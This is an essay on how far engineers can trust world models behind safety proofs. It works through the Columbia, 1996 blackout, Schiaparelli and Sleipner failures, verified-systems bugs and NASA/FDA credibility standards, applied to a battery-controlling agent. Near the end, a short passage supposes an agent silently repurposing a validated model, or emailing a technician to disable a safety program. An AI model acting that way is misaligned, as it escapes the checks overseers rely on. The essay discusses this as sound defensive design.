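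In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) simulated a problem in which the true parameter was 2.5. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method had a typical error of 0.49 with 11 observations and 0.54 with 61. Li and Xiong's own method, which restricts the form the discrepancy can take, had a typical error of about 0.01 and also extrapolated better than an older method. One restriction was that the discrepancy at the true parameter averages zero over the range of the data, which was exactly true in this test problem. In another simulation, their estimate stayed close to the truth even when they set that average wrong. But every version of the method relies on some assumption about the form of the discrepancy, and someone using it on a real battery would have to justify that assumption.

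### Can anyone show that a model is true?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, if those words mean showing that the model is true. They were writing about models of groundwater and rock chemistry that officials wanted to use to judge the safety of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

The argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because everything that affects its conclusion is in its premises. A model of an aquifer is open because it needs values for the rock's properties at every point, but people have drilled only a few holes to measure them. The model also divides the rock into blocks and averages over any detail smaller than a block. Even the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments and the rock.

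When a prediction from such a model fails, the modeller often can't tell which assumption is to blame. A successful prediction doesn't prove the model true, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors may have cancelled out. Inferring that the model is true from its success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate it with the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the author at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Successful predictions can only confirm a model to some degree, though many varied successes confirm it more than a few similar ones.

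In the battery example, the modeller closed the 2 °C gap by raising the resistance, but suppose the real cause is a clogged filter that weakens the cooling by a ninth. With the fans at the tested speed, both explanations predict the same steady temperature at every power level, so no number of tests at that speed could distinguish them. With the fans off, the model with the higher resistance predicts a temperature rise 12.5% larger than the model with the clogged filter. This difference would matter to an agent that switches the fans off to save electricity.

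Oreskes and colleagues also cite evidence of such failures from a review of five cases in which researchers returned to a groundwater model years later to compare its forecasts with events. None of the five forecasts was accurate, even though such models often match past data well. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they didn't expect. Five cases are too few to give a failure rate, and an aquifer is much harder to inspect than a battery. But a model of a battery can fail for the same two reasons when the cells age and the agent is new.

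### Adequate for a use

Rykiel (1996) found ecologists divided over validation, with some calling it essential and others calling it impossible. Many practitioners reply that validation is meant to show only that a model is accurate enough for a particular use, not that it is true. The National Research Council adds that people who refuse to use a model until it is "proven" may fail to act when action is needed, and gives climate models as an example.

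Oreskes and colleagues had already answered a version of this reply, from researchers working on Yucca Mountain who proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case complying with federal regulations. They objected that this leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate. This is a fair objection to the choice of purpose, but not to the idea of judging a model by its fitness for a purpose. The two sides are closer than their language suggests, because Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can support a model to a degree and ask modellers to state the limits of its agreement with reality, which is much what the National Research Council's validation statement does.

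A safety proof can rely on an inaccurate model if the model's error has a known bound and the proof leaves a margin at least that large. For example, if the model never predicts a temperature more than 3 °C too low, proving that the predicted peak stays below 42 °C shows that the real peak stays below 45 °C.

The proof requires the model to be adequate in every situation the policy can lead to, including combinations of conditions that nobody has tested. Any doubt about the bound also applies to the proof's conclusion. If the engineers are 99% sure that the bound holds, there is a 1% chance that the figure of one in a million doesn't apply to this battery.

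The demand is easier to meet if the agent stays inside the validation domain. The verifier can add this requirement to the specification and prove it one minute at a time. While the battery is inside the domain, the error bound holds, so if the predicted next state is inside the domain and farther from its edge than the error bound, the real next state is inside too. This can work for power and cell temperature, which the agent can control, but not for the weather. On a 38 °C day, the battery is outside the tested range whatever the agent does, so the operator needs either tests at that temperature or a rule that leaves the battery idle.

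## Cases where a tested or proved system met conditions its model left out

A rule that keeps the battery inside its tested range protects it only if the engineers know where that range ends and the model is right about everything that matters within it. Four engineering failures and one study of verified software show how either condition can fail. Investigators mostly study models after something has gone wrong, so these cases show how models fail, but not how often. The four failures involved simulations and formulas, not proofs, but a proof about any of those models would have had the same errors in its premises.

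### Columbia and the Crater tool

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Managers wanted to know by 24 January, with the shuttle in orbit, whether the damage was dangerous. For the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside, engineers used Crater, a formula for how deep a piece of debris goes into a tile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

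p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of the debris's speed that drives it into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985.

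Engineers had tested Crater by firing small pieces of foam and dropping ice onto single tiles. No test piece was larger than 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. The Board's report compares that limit with two estimates of the size of Columbia's foam. The largest early estimate from the launch film was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the largest test piece. The Board's best estimate is 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. The lower figure fits the investigators' estimate of the foam's weight, since 1.67 pounds of foam at 2.4 pounds per cubic foot takes up about 1,200 cubic inches.

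In other respects, the foam was ordinary:

| Quantity | Range in which engineers had checked Crater | Columbia's foam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

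For debris of a given shape, material and speed, the formula predicts a depth proportional to the diameter. It therefore predicts that a 6-inch piece will go three times as deep as a 2-inch piece, but no test had shown whether real tiles behave that way.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction. They considered Crater conservative because it had overestimated the depth of damage in the tests with small pieces, and its formula left out a dense layer at the bottom of each tile that is much stronger than the rest. They concluded that the foam had not gone through the tile.

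The point about the dense layer was sensible physics, although Crater could not show whether that layer would stop such a large piece. The other reason was much weaker, because Crater's tendency to overestimate damage was known only from tests with small pieces, as was everything else known about the formula. The Board says that Crater's precision outside its tested limits is unknown, so it could have overestimated or underestimated the damage.

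The foam had in fact hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers had also considered this possibility, using a similar formula that others had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. The formula predicted that debris would go through a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. Only one of their scenarios had the foam hitting the front edge, at 21 degrees, and they judged that this would be safe because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

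On 1 February, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing's front edge and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. Investigators later fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel from another shuttle at 777 feet per second, making a hole of about 16 by 17 inches. A similar shot at a different panel had made only a 5.5-inch crack, so even a full-size test could have been misleading if it was run only once.

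Since the foam missed the tiles, the accident doesn't show whether Crater's prediction for them was right. The mistake was to use both formulas far outside their validation domains and then to overrule their warnings. A proof can safely rely on a sound over-approximation, but a model that has overestimated the danger in every test so far may still underestimate it in other conditions. For example, the battery model could overestimate the temperature at every power level up to 60% and underestimate it at full power. The Board recommended that NASA develop and validate better impact models, and NASA later wrote a general standard for models and simulations.

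### The blackout of 10 August 1996

Unlike the engineers in the Columbia case, who overruled a warning, the planners of the western North American power grid had a model that showed no sign of trouble.

On a hot Saturday afternoon, a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged too close to a tree and failed. Its 1,300 megawatts moved to other lines and overloaded some of them. About five minutes later, two smaller lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to shut down one after another because their protection equipment malfunctioned. Power surged back and forth across the region about once every four seconds. The surges grew until the main lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid split into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

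Engineers measure such oscillations by their damping, which is positive when the swings die out and negative when they grow. Recordings from the last seconds before the break-up show a damping of −7.6%, which makes each swing about 60% larger than the one before. In the standard planning model, damping was about +8%, which would have made each swing about 40% smaller.

That comparison comes from *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) and a discussion printed with it. The three engineers worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the region's transmission network. They ran the standard model, a database of information each utility had contributed about its own equipment, with the actual power flows from just before the break-up and the actual sequence of failures. In the simulation, the oscillations were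 stable, voltage did not decline, and the dip in frequency after the generators shut down was only 60% as deep as the recorded one.

To reproduce the event, they had to make five changes:

- They replaced a simplified model of the long direct-current line to Los Angeles with a detailed one. The real line's controls had made the oscillations worse, while the simulated line carried constant power throughout.
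- They added the automatic controls that raise output at other power plants after a loss. These had drawn more power from plants further up the Columbia River and put more strain on the lines. Planners typically left such controls out of simulations of this kind.
- They stopped the large steam plants from responding to the drop in frequency, because in reality such plants can take minutes to do so.
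- They added the voltage controls and limits of generators along the lower Columbia River, some of which were giving less support than the model assumed.
- They changed how customers' demand responds to voltage. The old model drew constant current everywhere in the Northwest and Canada, but on a hot day much of the demand comes from motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

After the first four changes, the simulated oscillations still died out too easily. The change in demand corrected most of this error, and the final damping was −6.4% in the simulation, compared with −7.6% in the recordings.

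The engineers picked the changes to fit this one event, so the close match is calibration rather than validation. In the printed discussion, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs report that they had matched the same event mainly by using different assumptions about demand, without modelling motors at all. They thought demand and the generators' own controls mattered most, and that the direct-current line and the automatic output controls were secondary. Kosterev and colleagues replied that some of the other team's settings had no physical basis, and that a good fit for one set of conditions may be a poor fit for others.

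The two accounts implied different repairs. With their model, Morison and colleagues found that retuning stabilisers at three plants in southern California would have prevented the growing oscillations. Kosterev and colleagues found that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the outage. Both repairs may have been useful, but a planner certifying the grid against future disturbances would need to know which account of the mechanism was right.

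In the same discussion, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that a working group of the region's utilities had apparently reported all of these modelling problems years earlier, except perhaps the one involving the direct-current line. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the utilities had approved recommendations from the group but had not put them into practice. The planners could therefore have known that their model was too optimistic, and the failure was partly that existing evidence wasn't used. After the blackout, the region began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and to check the models against the results, according to the CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

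### Schiaparelli's parachute

Schiaparelli was a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016 to demonstrate landing technology for a later mission. Nobody can rehearse a complete Mars landing on Earth, so ESA relied on a simulator. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of ESA's inquiry, describes it as the only tool for checking before the landing that the whole descent would work. The simulator combined models of the atmosphere, the parachute, the sensors, the thrusters and the control software. Engineers set the design margins by running it many times with randomly varied inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and NASA uses the same approach.

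On 19 October 2016, the parachute opened as planned at about twice the speed of sound. The lander then swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range, and this led to the crash in several steps:

1. The sensor raised a flag to indicate that the true rotation was beyond its range.
2. For as long as the flag was up, the control software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. In reality it was swinging back and forth.
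3. The software added up this imaginary rotation, and its estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees. According to the estimate, the lander was almost upside down.
4. When the radar measured the distance to the ground, the software converted it to an altitude by multiplying by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the altitude came out as kilometres below the surface.
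5. The software then released the parachute and fired the braking thrusters for only three seconds, because by its calculation the landing was over.

The lander fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second (540 km/h).

The simulator's parachute model left out how a parachute's open area pulsates at supersonic speed. The inquiry concluded that these pulsations alone could explain the fast swinging. Monte Carlo simulation could not make up for the omission, because it varies only a model's inputs. More runs would have made the results more precise, but the simulated parachute still would not have pulsated. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if one model, such as the parachute's, is not representative enough, the whole analysis gives meaningless results.

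The design also left too little margin for uncertain inputs. Some simulations had shown rotation of more than 150 degrees per second even without the pulsations, and the inquiry judged the margin above that figure clearly inadequate. Nobody reran the worst of those simulations under harsher conditions, and the designers never treated an overloaded sensor as a hazard.

Better evidence, from NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier Mars landings, indicated that such violent motion was to be expected. When NASA engineers simulated Schiaparelli's descent with their own parachute model after the crash, the motion exceeded the sensor's range in many runs. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but the test would not have helped, because it would have taken place below the speed of sound and the pulsations become severe only well above that speed. A successful test might even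 have raised confidence in the wrong model.

The inquiry identified three root causes besides the parachute model. One was the project's mistaken belief that the sensor's flag stayed up for 15 milliseconds. It stayed up much longer, but nobody had measured this when accepting the sensor. At 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds of imaginary rotation adds only about 2 degrees of error, while an error of 165 degrees takes more than a second. The main contractor had written the simulator's model of the sensor without having the supplier formally check it. The test bench did not reveal the mistake either, because engineers could not make the real sensor register motion there.

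The other two causes were poor management of subcontractors and a design with too few defences against unexpected events. The software detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed. But the designers had considered only a faulty radar, and had overlooked the possibility that the estimated orientation was wrong. Because landing without radar was impossible, they had programmed the software to use the radar reading anyway after five seconds. The inquiry recommended simple checks, such as checking that the altitude is not negative and has not dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second.

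Tolker-Nielsen adds that with a 15-millisecond flag, the landing would probably have succeeded, and that nobody would then have found the other root causes. ESA would have counted a flight whose parachute model was badly wrong as evidence for its simulator. A record of successful missions is therefore weak evidence about a model's individual parts, and we can't infer from the number of investigated failures how many models contain similar errors.

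### The Sleipner A platform

One of the main errors at Sleipner A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, was in the arithmetic, whereas the errors in the Schiaparelli and 1996 grid cases were mainly about how the equipment behaves.

The platform was to stand on a concrete base 110 metres high, made of 24 hollow cells that kept it afloat during construction. On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million.

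The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular gap between neighbouring cells. Tricells were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to withstand its full pressure. The designers had calculated the forces in the walls with the finite-element method, which divides a structure into small blocks called elements and computes the stresses in each. They used 23,000 elements for the whole base. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), which covers the owner's investigation, reports that the computed shear force at the wall that failed was 53% of the correct value. Shear force tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. The real force was therefore 1.9 times the computed one, more than the intended safety factor of 1.5 could cover.

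The equations for the forces were correct. An engineer can find this shear force by hand, because the pressure is the same along the wall and, by symmetry, each end carries half the load. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis for engineers who use such simulations, applies a pressure of one newton per square metre to a 5-metre wall. The total load is 5 newtons per metre of height, so the shear force at each end is 2.5 newtons per metre of height.

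NAFEMS used elements as coarse and distorted as the original ones and got a shear force about 48% too low at the point where the program calculates the stress. Undistorted rectangular elements of similar size gave the right value at that point, so their shape mattered as well as their size. The designers had used a coarse mesh because they were modelling the whole base at once and had limited computing power.

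Refining the mesh would have given engineers a warning. In the re-analysis, the shear force calculated from the stresses by a common method changed a great deal as the elements got smaller. On the coarsest meshes, the force on one side of the critical section pointed the wrong way, and on the finest mesh the results for the two sides still differed by about 20% of the true value. An engineer could instead have got the exact shear force from any of these meshes by adding up the forces at the corners of the elements, which balance the applied load.

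The designers also overestimated the wall's strength, because the building code's formula overstated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) describe this in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, based on an analysis they carried out for the firm responsible for the design.

| Water pressure on the tricell wall, as a depth of water | Depth |
| --- | --- |
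| Greatest pressure expected while fitting the deck | 70 metres |
| Pressure the wall should have withstood, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 metres |
| Failure predicted by the building code's formula | 120 metres |
| Failure predicted by the later analysis | 62 metres |
| Actual failure | About 65 metres |

The later analysis came close to the actual depth, but the analysts already knew that depth. The builder provided independent evidence by having eight full-scale sections of the structure tested. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Draugen Industriminne, 2018) reports that these tests confirmed the causes.

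The steel reinforcing bars across the corners of the tricell were also too short to anchor properly in the walls. Collins and colleagues calculated that bars half a metre longer, or more reinforcement higher up the wall, would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water. It would probably have survived that day, but with much less than the intended margin. The owner's investigators concluded that the design would have been wrong even with correct forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. Correcting the mesh would therefore have removed only one of the errors.

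The designers used software from earlier platforms of the same type to check several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads. Engineers then checked by hand the places the software had selected as most critical. The software made that selection using the same wrong forces and the same formula that overestimated strength, so it left out the tricell walls. Formal quality assurance also missed the problem. An operator would make a similar mistake by using the battery model to predict which cell gets hottest and putting the only temperature probe there.

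The company needed a replacement quickly, and correcting the software would have been slow, so engineers designed the new base by hand, using methods from before computers were common. Most of it had been built by the time new computer results were available. The base was joined to its deck in April 1993.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that, unlike the previous four, had formal proofs. A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers at once, such as a database that keeps copies of its data on different machines in case one fails. Distributed systems are a natural use for formal verification because messages can arrive in any order and machines can crash at any moment.

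The three systems were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all from research groups. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | 69% |
| The specification | 3 | 19% |
| The verification tools | 2 | 13% |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers, and others undermined the verification. All 16 involved things the proofs took for granted. The 11 in the connecting code broke assumptions about how the proved part's surroundings behave, and those assumptions are its world model. For example, a network can deliver the same message twice. Chapar's proof assumed this would not happen, and its connecting code did not prevent it, so a duplicate could leave the stored data inconsistent. The attacker model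 in ARIA's cybersecurity plans would have accounted for such a duplicate.

When a specification omits a requirement, the current program may still satisfy it, but the verifier could also accept programs that don't. One bug in the verification tools could make a crash of the prover look like a successful verification. Independently checking a proof certificate would protect against that, since a crashed prover leaves no certificate to check.

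Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate. Protocol mistakes are a well-known problem in unverified systems, so this is strong evidence that the proofs prevented them. For the battery, we should similarly expect the table of bounds to be correct and look for problems in the sensors, fans, transition probabilities and wording of the 45 °C rule.

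Fonseca and colleagues found the 16 bugs by deliberately looking for mistakes in three research systems, which had not been through years of commercial use, and they may have missed some, so the count is not a failure rate. But the location of the bugs is useful to anyone planning tests. The team built testing tools aimed at the boundary between the proved and unproved code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

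### The errors and the checks that could have caught them

Most of the checks in this table needed only evidence or methods available at the time. But the right check is easier to choose after a failure, and a team that had run one of these checks could still have missed another error in the same system.

| Case | Error in the model or its use | Check that could have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
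| Columbia, 2003 | Engineers applied formulas to foam about 400 times larger than the test pieces, and assumed they would still overestimate the damage | Firing full-size foam at tiles and wing panels |
| Western blackout, 1996 | The model left out important controls and misrepresented power plants and customers' demand | Testing power plants and comparing simulations with recordings of earlier disturbances |
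| Schiaparelli, 2016 | The parachute model left out pulsations and the margins were thin; the sensor's flag lasted longer than assumed | Comparing the parachute model with NASA's supersonic data, and overloading the real sensor in a test |
| Sleipner A, 1991 | Coarse, distorted elements understated the shear force, and a formula overstated the wall's strength | Calculating the shear force by hand, and loading a full-scale joint until it broke |
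| Verified distributed systems, 2017 | Proofs relied on wrong assumptions about their surroundings, incomplete specifications and faulty tools | Testing the boundary between proved and unproved code, reviewing the specifications and checking proofs independently |

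## Standards for deciding how far to trust a model

Engineers can't run every possible check on a model, and they don't know in advance which one would catch an error. Several organisations have written standards for how much evidence a model needs. Their main principle is that the more harm a wrong model could cause, the stronger the evidence for it should be. The battery model therefore needs much stronger evidence once it is used to justify letting an agent run the battery unattended.

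### Model risk in V&V 40

ASME published the standard V&V 40 in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell such devices, built its own guidance on the standard in 2023. A webinar on the guidance, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), explains the steps:

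1. State the question of interest, a specific question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.
2. State the context of use: what the model represents, how its outputs help to answer the question, and what other evidence will count. For the implant, engineers might combine simulations with fatigue tests.
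3. Rate the model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. It is high if the simulation is the only evidence.
4. Rate the decision consequence, the harm that a wrong decision could do. This can range from minor inconvenience to serious injury or death.
5. Combine the two ratings into the model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.

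The engineers then choose credibility factors, which are aspects of the evidence such as the number of samples in a test. For each factor they list levels of rigour, for example one sample, several samples, or enough for a statistical analysis. A medium model risk could justify the middle level.

V&V 40 assumes that engineers will validate a model with controlled laboratory tests. That suits a model of how an implant heats up in an MRI scanner, but other models need different kinds of evidence. The FDA's guidance therefore lists eight categories of evidence, including laboratory tests, data from animals or patients, and comparisons with whole populations. The manufacturer justifies its plan in advance, can ask the FDA to comment on it, and judges afterwards whether the results support the intended use. The FDA doesn't specify how much credibility each type of application needs, leaving that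 to case-by-case judgement.

The guidance covers only models based on first principles, such as physics-based and mechanistic models, and the first-principles parts of hybrid models. It excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. If the battery were a medical device, the guidance would cover a model built from heat-flow equations but not a neural network trained on temperature logs.

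### A model of patients on ventilators

In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a simulation of adults on ventilators. The simulation is for testing software that gradually reduces a ventilator's support as the patient recovers, before anyone tries it on patients. In their hypothetical case, they rated the model influence medium because laboratory tests and clinical data would also inform the decision. They rated the consequence low because alarms, clinicians and later tests would keep a wrong decision from harming anyone. The overall model risk was medium-low.

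A prediction was acceptable if it was within a 90% confidence interval or if its average error was at most 10%. Where neither rule applied, a well-reasoned justification was enough. The model met these criteria in all five validation tests against published data.

In a further test, the researchers fitted the model to recordings from four patients, fixed its parameters and predicted a later part of each recording. The typical error in lung volume ranged from 21 to 118 millilitres and was largest for the patient whose ventilator pressure setting changed during the predicted part. One patient is little evidence, but the large error is a concern because the model is meant to test software that adjusts ventilator pressure.

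Hennigs and colleagues concluded that the model was fit for its medium-low-risk use, but they had not finished checking the program for bugs and numerical errors, so their results depend on the code being correct. They would also want more patients and independent validation before a higher-risk use. For instance, if a company replaced clinical tests with the simulation, the influence and the consequence would both rise, and the same evidence would no longer be enough.

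The researchers also scored the evidence from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good), and the overall average was 2.15. The highest score, 3.29, was for the model's plausibility, which they judged from the literature and expert opinion. The lowest, 1.58, was for the comparison with the four patients. Hennigs and colleagues were wise to use the scores only to supplement their judgement, since expert approval can't make up for having so few patients.

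### NASA's grades and permitted uses

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations in response to the Columbia investigation and published the first full version in 2008. V&V 40 later adapted several concepts from it. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B, also weighs a model's influence against the consequences of the decision. The highest level of influence, "controlling", means the model is the only information supporting the decision.

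Engineers assess five factors for the model itself, such as the quality of its data and its validation, and six for each set of results, such as how well the uncertainty is understood. The standard illustrates this with grades from 0 to 4. For validation, they are roughly:

| Grade | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | All outputs agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, across its full range of operation |
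| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, across much of its range |
| 2 | Some important outputs agree with measurements on a representative system |
| 1 | The model's concept and design suit the problem |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

For grades 2 to 4, agreement with a more detailed model also counts if that model has itself met the grade. The grades are ordinal, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. NASA advises against combining the grades for different factors, for example by averaging them.

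The standard also distinguishes three kinds of use. A permissible use is a purpose for which the organisation formally allows the model, given the model's assumptions and the range of its tests. A proposed use is a specific application somebody wants, and the actual use is what people do with the model. Engineers have to compare the proposed use with the permissible uses. If they use the model outside its limits anyway, they must attach a warning to the results that gives the limit, how far they exceeded it and how this may affect the results. For the Crater formula, engineers would have had to warn that the foam might be 640 times larger than any test piece.

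Managers may still go ahead after such a warning. NASA sets no minimum grades and requires only that engineers determine and report them.

### Extending the standards to AI models

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), still a draft, applies part of V&V 40 to AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It keeps V&V 40's question of interest, context of use and model risk. Developers then plan their evidence around the model's training data, training and evaluation. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*.

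In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposed rating each device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). These two ratings resemble model influence and decision consequence, but they apply to the device itself rather than to a model used to test it. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers, supports the idea but wants changes. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

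In the February handbook for its standard, NASA (2026) says the standard should apply in most cases where an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, but is less applicable to chatbots and transcription tools. A neural network that predicts the battery's temperature would fall under the standard, but a chatbot that helps an engineer write the report generally would not.

The handbook recommends evidence that the training data are sufficient, that they include abnormal conditions, and that developers have checked them for coincidental patterns. A model trained on data that are "too clean" can fail on noisy real inputs. The validation data must be independent of the training data. Outsiders may be unable to check this, because developers of "open" models often publish the trained network but not the data used to train it.

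Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that the duty to validate a learned world model should depend on its intended use. This makes sense for the battery, since a wrong prediction can overheat a cell whether it came from an equation or a neural network. The FDA still has reason to treat equations and networks differently when weighing evidence, because conservation of energy has support from far beyond the battery's logs, which a network trained only on those logs lacks.

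### Applying V&V 40 to the battery

For the battery, the question of interest is whether the new policy keeps the daily probability of a cell exceeding 45 °C at or below one in a million. The context of use is that the verifier calculates a bound from the world model, and the operator relies on it to decide whether the agent may run the battery unattended.

If this decision rests mainly on the proof, model influence is at its highest. For this question, it should stay there even if the battery has also run for a year under the new policy without trouble. Such experience with the real system would lower the model's influence on NASA's scale, but a year is far too short to confirm the operator's limit, and the figure of one in a million still comes almost entirely from the model.

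The consequence rating is also high, because a battery fire can kill. The FDA recommends considering how probable the harm is as well as how severe. But the operator can't take that probability from the certificate, because the rating covers what happens if the certificate is wrong.

With both ratings high, the guarantee needs the strongest evidence for every factor that matters. The operator can also lower the consequence without improving the model, as alarms and clinicians did for the ventilator software. For example, the operator could install a separate switch that disconnects the battery at 44 °C. The switch would need its own evidence, including that its sensor isn't on the same cool part of the casing as the agent's.

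### What the grades can't supply

An engineer might grade the battery model on four of NASA's factors as follows:

| Factor | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source data | 2 | Most data have documented sources, but the formula for heat at high current comes from tests on new cells |
| Validation | 2 | The tests stop at an air temperature of 30 °C and 60% power |
| Use | 1 | The agent is new and would take the battery outside the tested range |
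| Uncertainty | 4 | The modeller has carried all known sources of uncertainty through to the result |

The 4 for uncertainty is correct under the standard even though the model omits fan failures, because the grade covers only known sources.

None of these grades can be converted into ε, the error bound that a proof about the real battery needs. Even a 4 for validation does not imply a particular ε, because the project decides how closely prediction and measurement must agree. The standard requires at least that their uncertainty intervals overlap. In the earlier battery test, the 95% interval was about 39.3 to 42.7 °C for the prediction and 42.0 to 44.0 °C for the measurement. These overlap, so the test would meet the minimum even though the model's best estimate was 2 °C too low. A stricter project could require agreement within half a degree, but the grade would still not show how often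 larger errors occur.

The case for these frameworks is that they expose missing evidence that a single number would hide. The certificate gives the same one-in-a-million figure whether or not anyone has tested the battery on a hot day. The grade of 1 for use would come with a warning that the agent may charge at full power at 38 °C, although the tests only covered air temperatures up to 30 °C and power up to 60%. The operator would then know which tests to pay for. NASA also recommends recording significant processes and scenarios that the uncertainty analysis left out, which might prompt someone to consider the fans.

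This is a good defence as long as people use the grades to find gaps. A team that grades its own model has an incentive to be generous, so it matters who grades it. For the top grade in technical review, NASA requires independent reviewers to assess the other factors themselves and reproduce the results.

### Agents without a fixed context of use

The battery's context of use can be stated in two sentences. For a general-purpose agent that answers email, writes software and orders equipment, the question of interest becomes "Is the agent safe?", which the FDA considers too broad even for a single device. Model risk also varies by task, because a mistake in a power plant's control software has far more serious consequences than a mistake in a party invitation. A single rating for everything the agent might do would have to be set at the highest level, and it would require evidence about situations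 nobody has listed.

NASA's comparison of proposed and permissible uses also works best when people propose the uses. A general-purpose agent may choose its next task hundreds of times a day. Suppose the operator also lets the battery's agent trade electricity. The agent starts charging whenever the price drops, and engineers who validated the model for a fixed charging schedule may not notice that the agent is now using it for a different purpose.

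Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, include this kind of failure in a framework for AI agents that do engineering work. If the context of use widens, their system should mark earlier results as needing revalidation instead of silently reusing them. In tests, they found 0 hazardous changes out of 29, but they stress that this result measures conformance to a closed set of specifications and is "not a safety probability". The system also cannot react to unrecorded changes.

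A developer can avoid part of the problem by basing the context of use on the equipment an agent can control instead of on its tasks. For example, every command to the battery could pass through a fixed program that blocks charging outside the tested range. Engineers could then apply V&V 40 to the battery and this program, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The agent's emails and software would need separate assessments. So would harm that arises only from a combination of actions, such as an email that persuades a technician to switch the program off.

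## World models that are learned or written by AI

A general-purpose agent needs a model of each new situation. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that building each one by hand is impractical. Even an agent with a single job may need a model that nobody can write down. If the agent steers by camera, its model has to generate the camera's images, and no simple formula predicts how a wet street at dusk will look in them.

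Designers can get around this by training a neural network on recordings until it predicts what comes next, or by describing the situation in words and having a language model write the world model as a program.

### How the evidence differs

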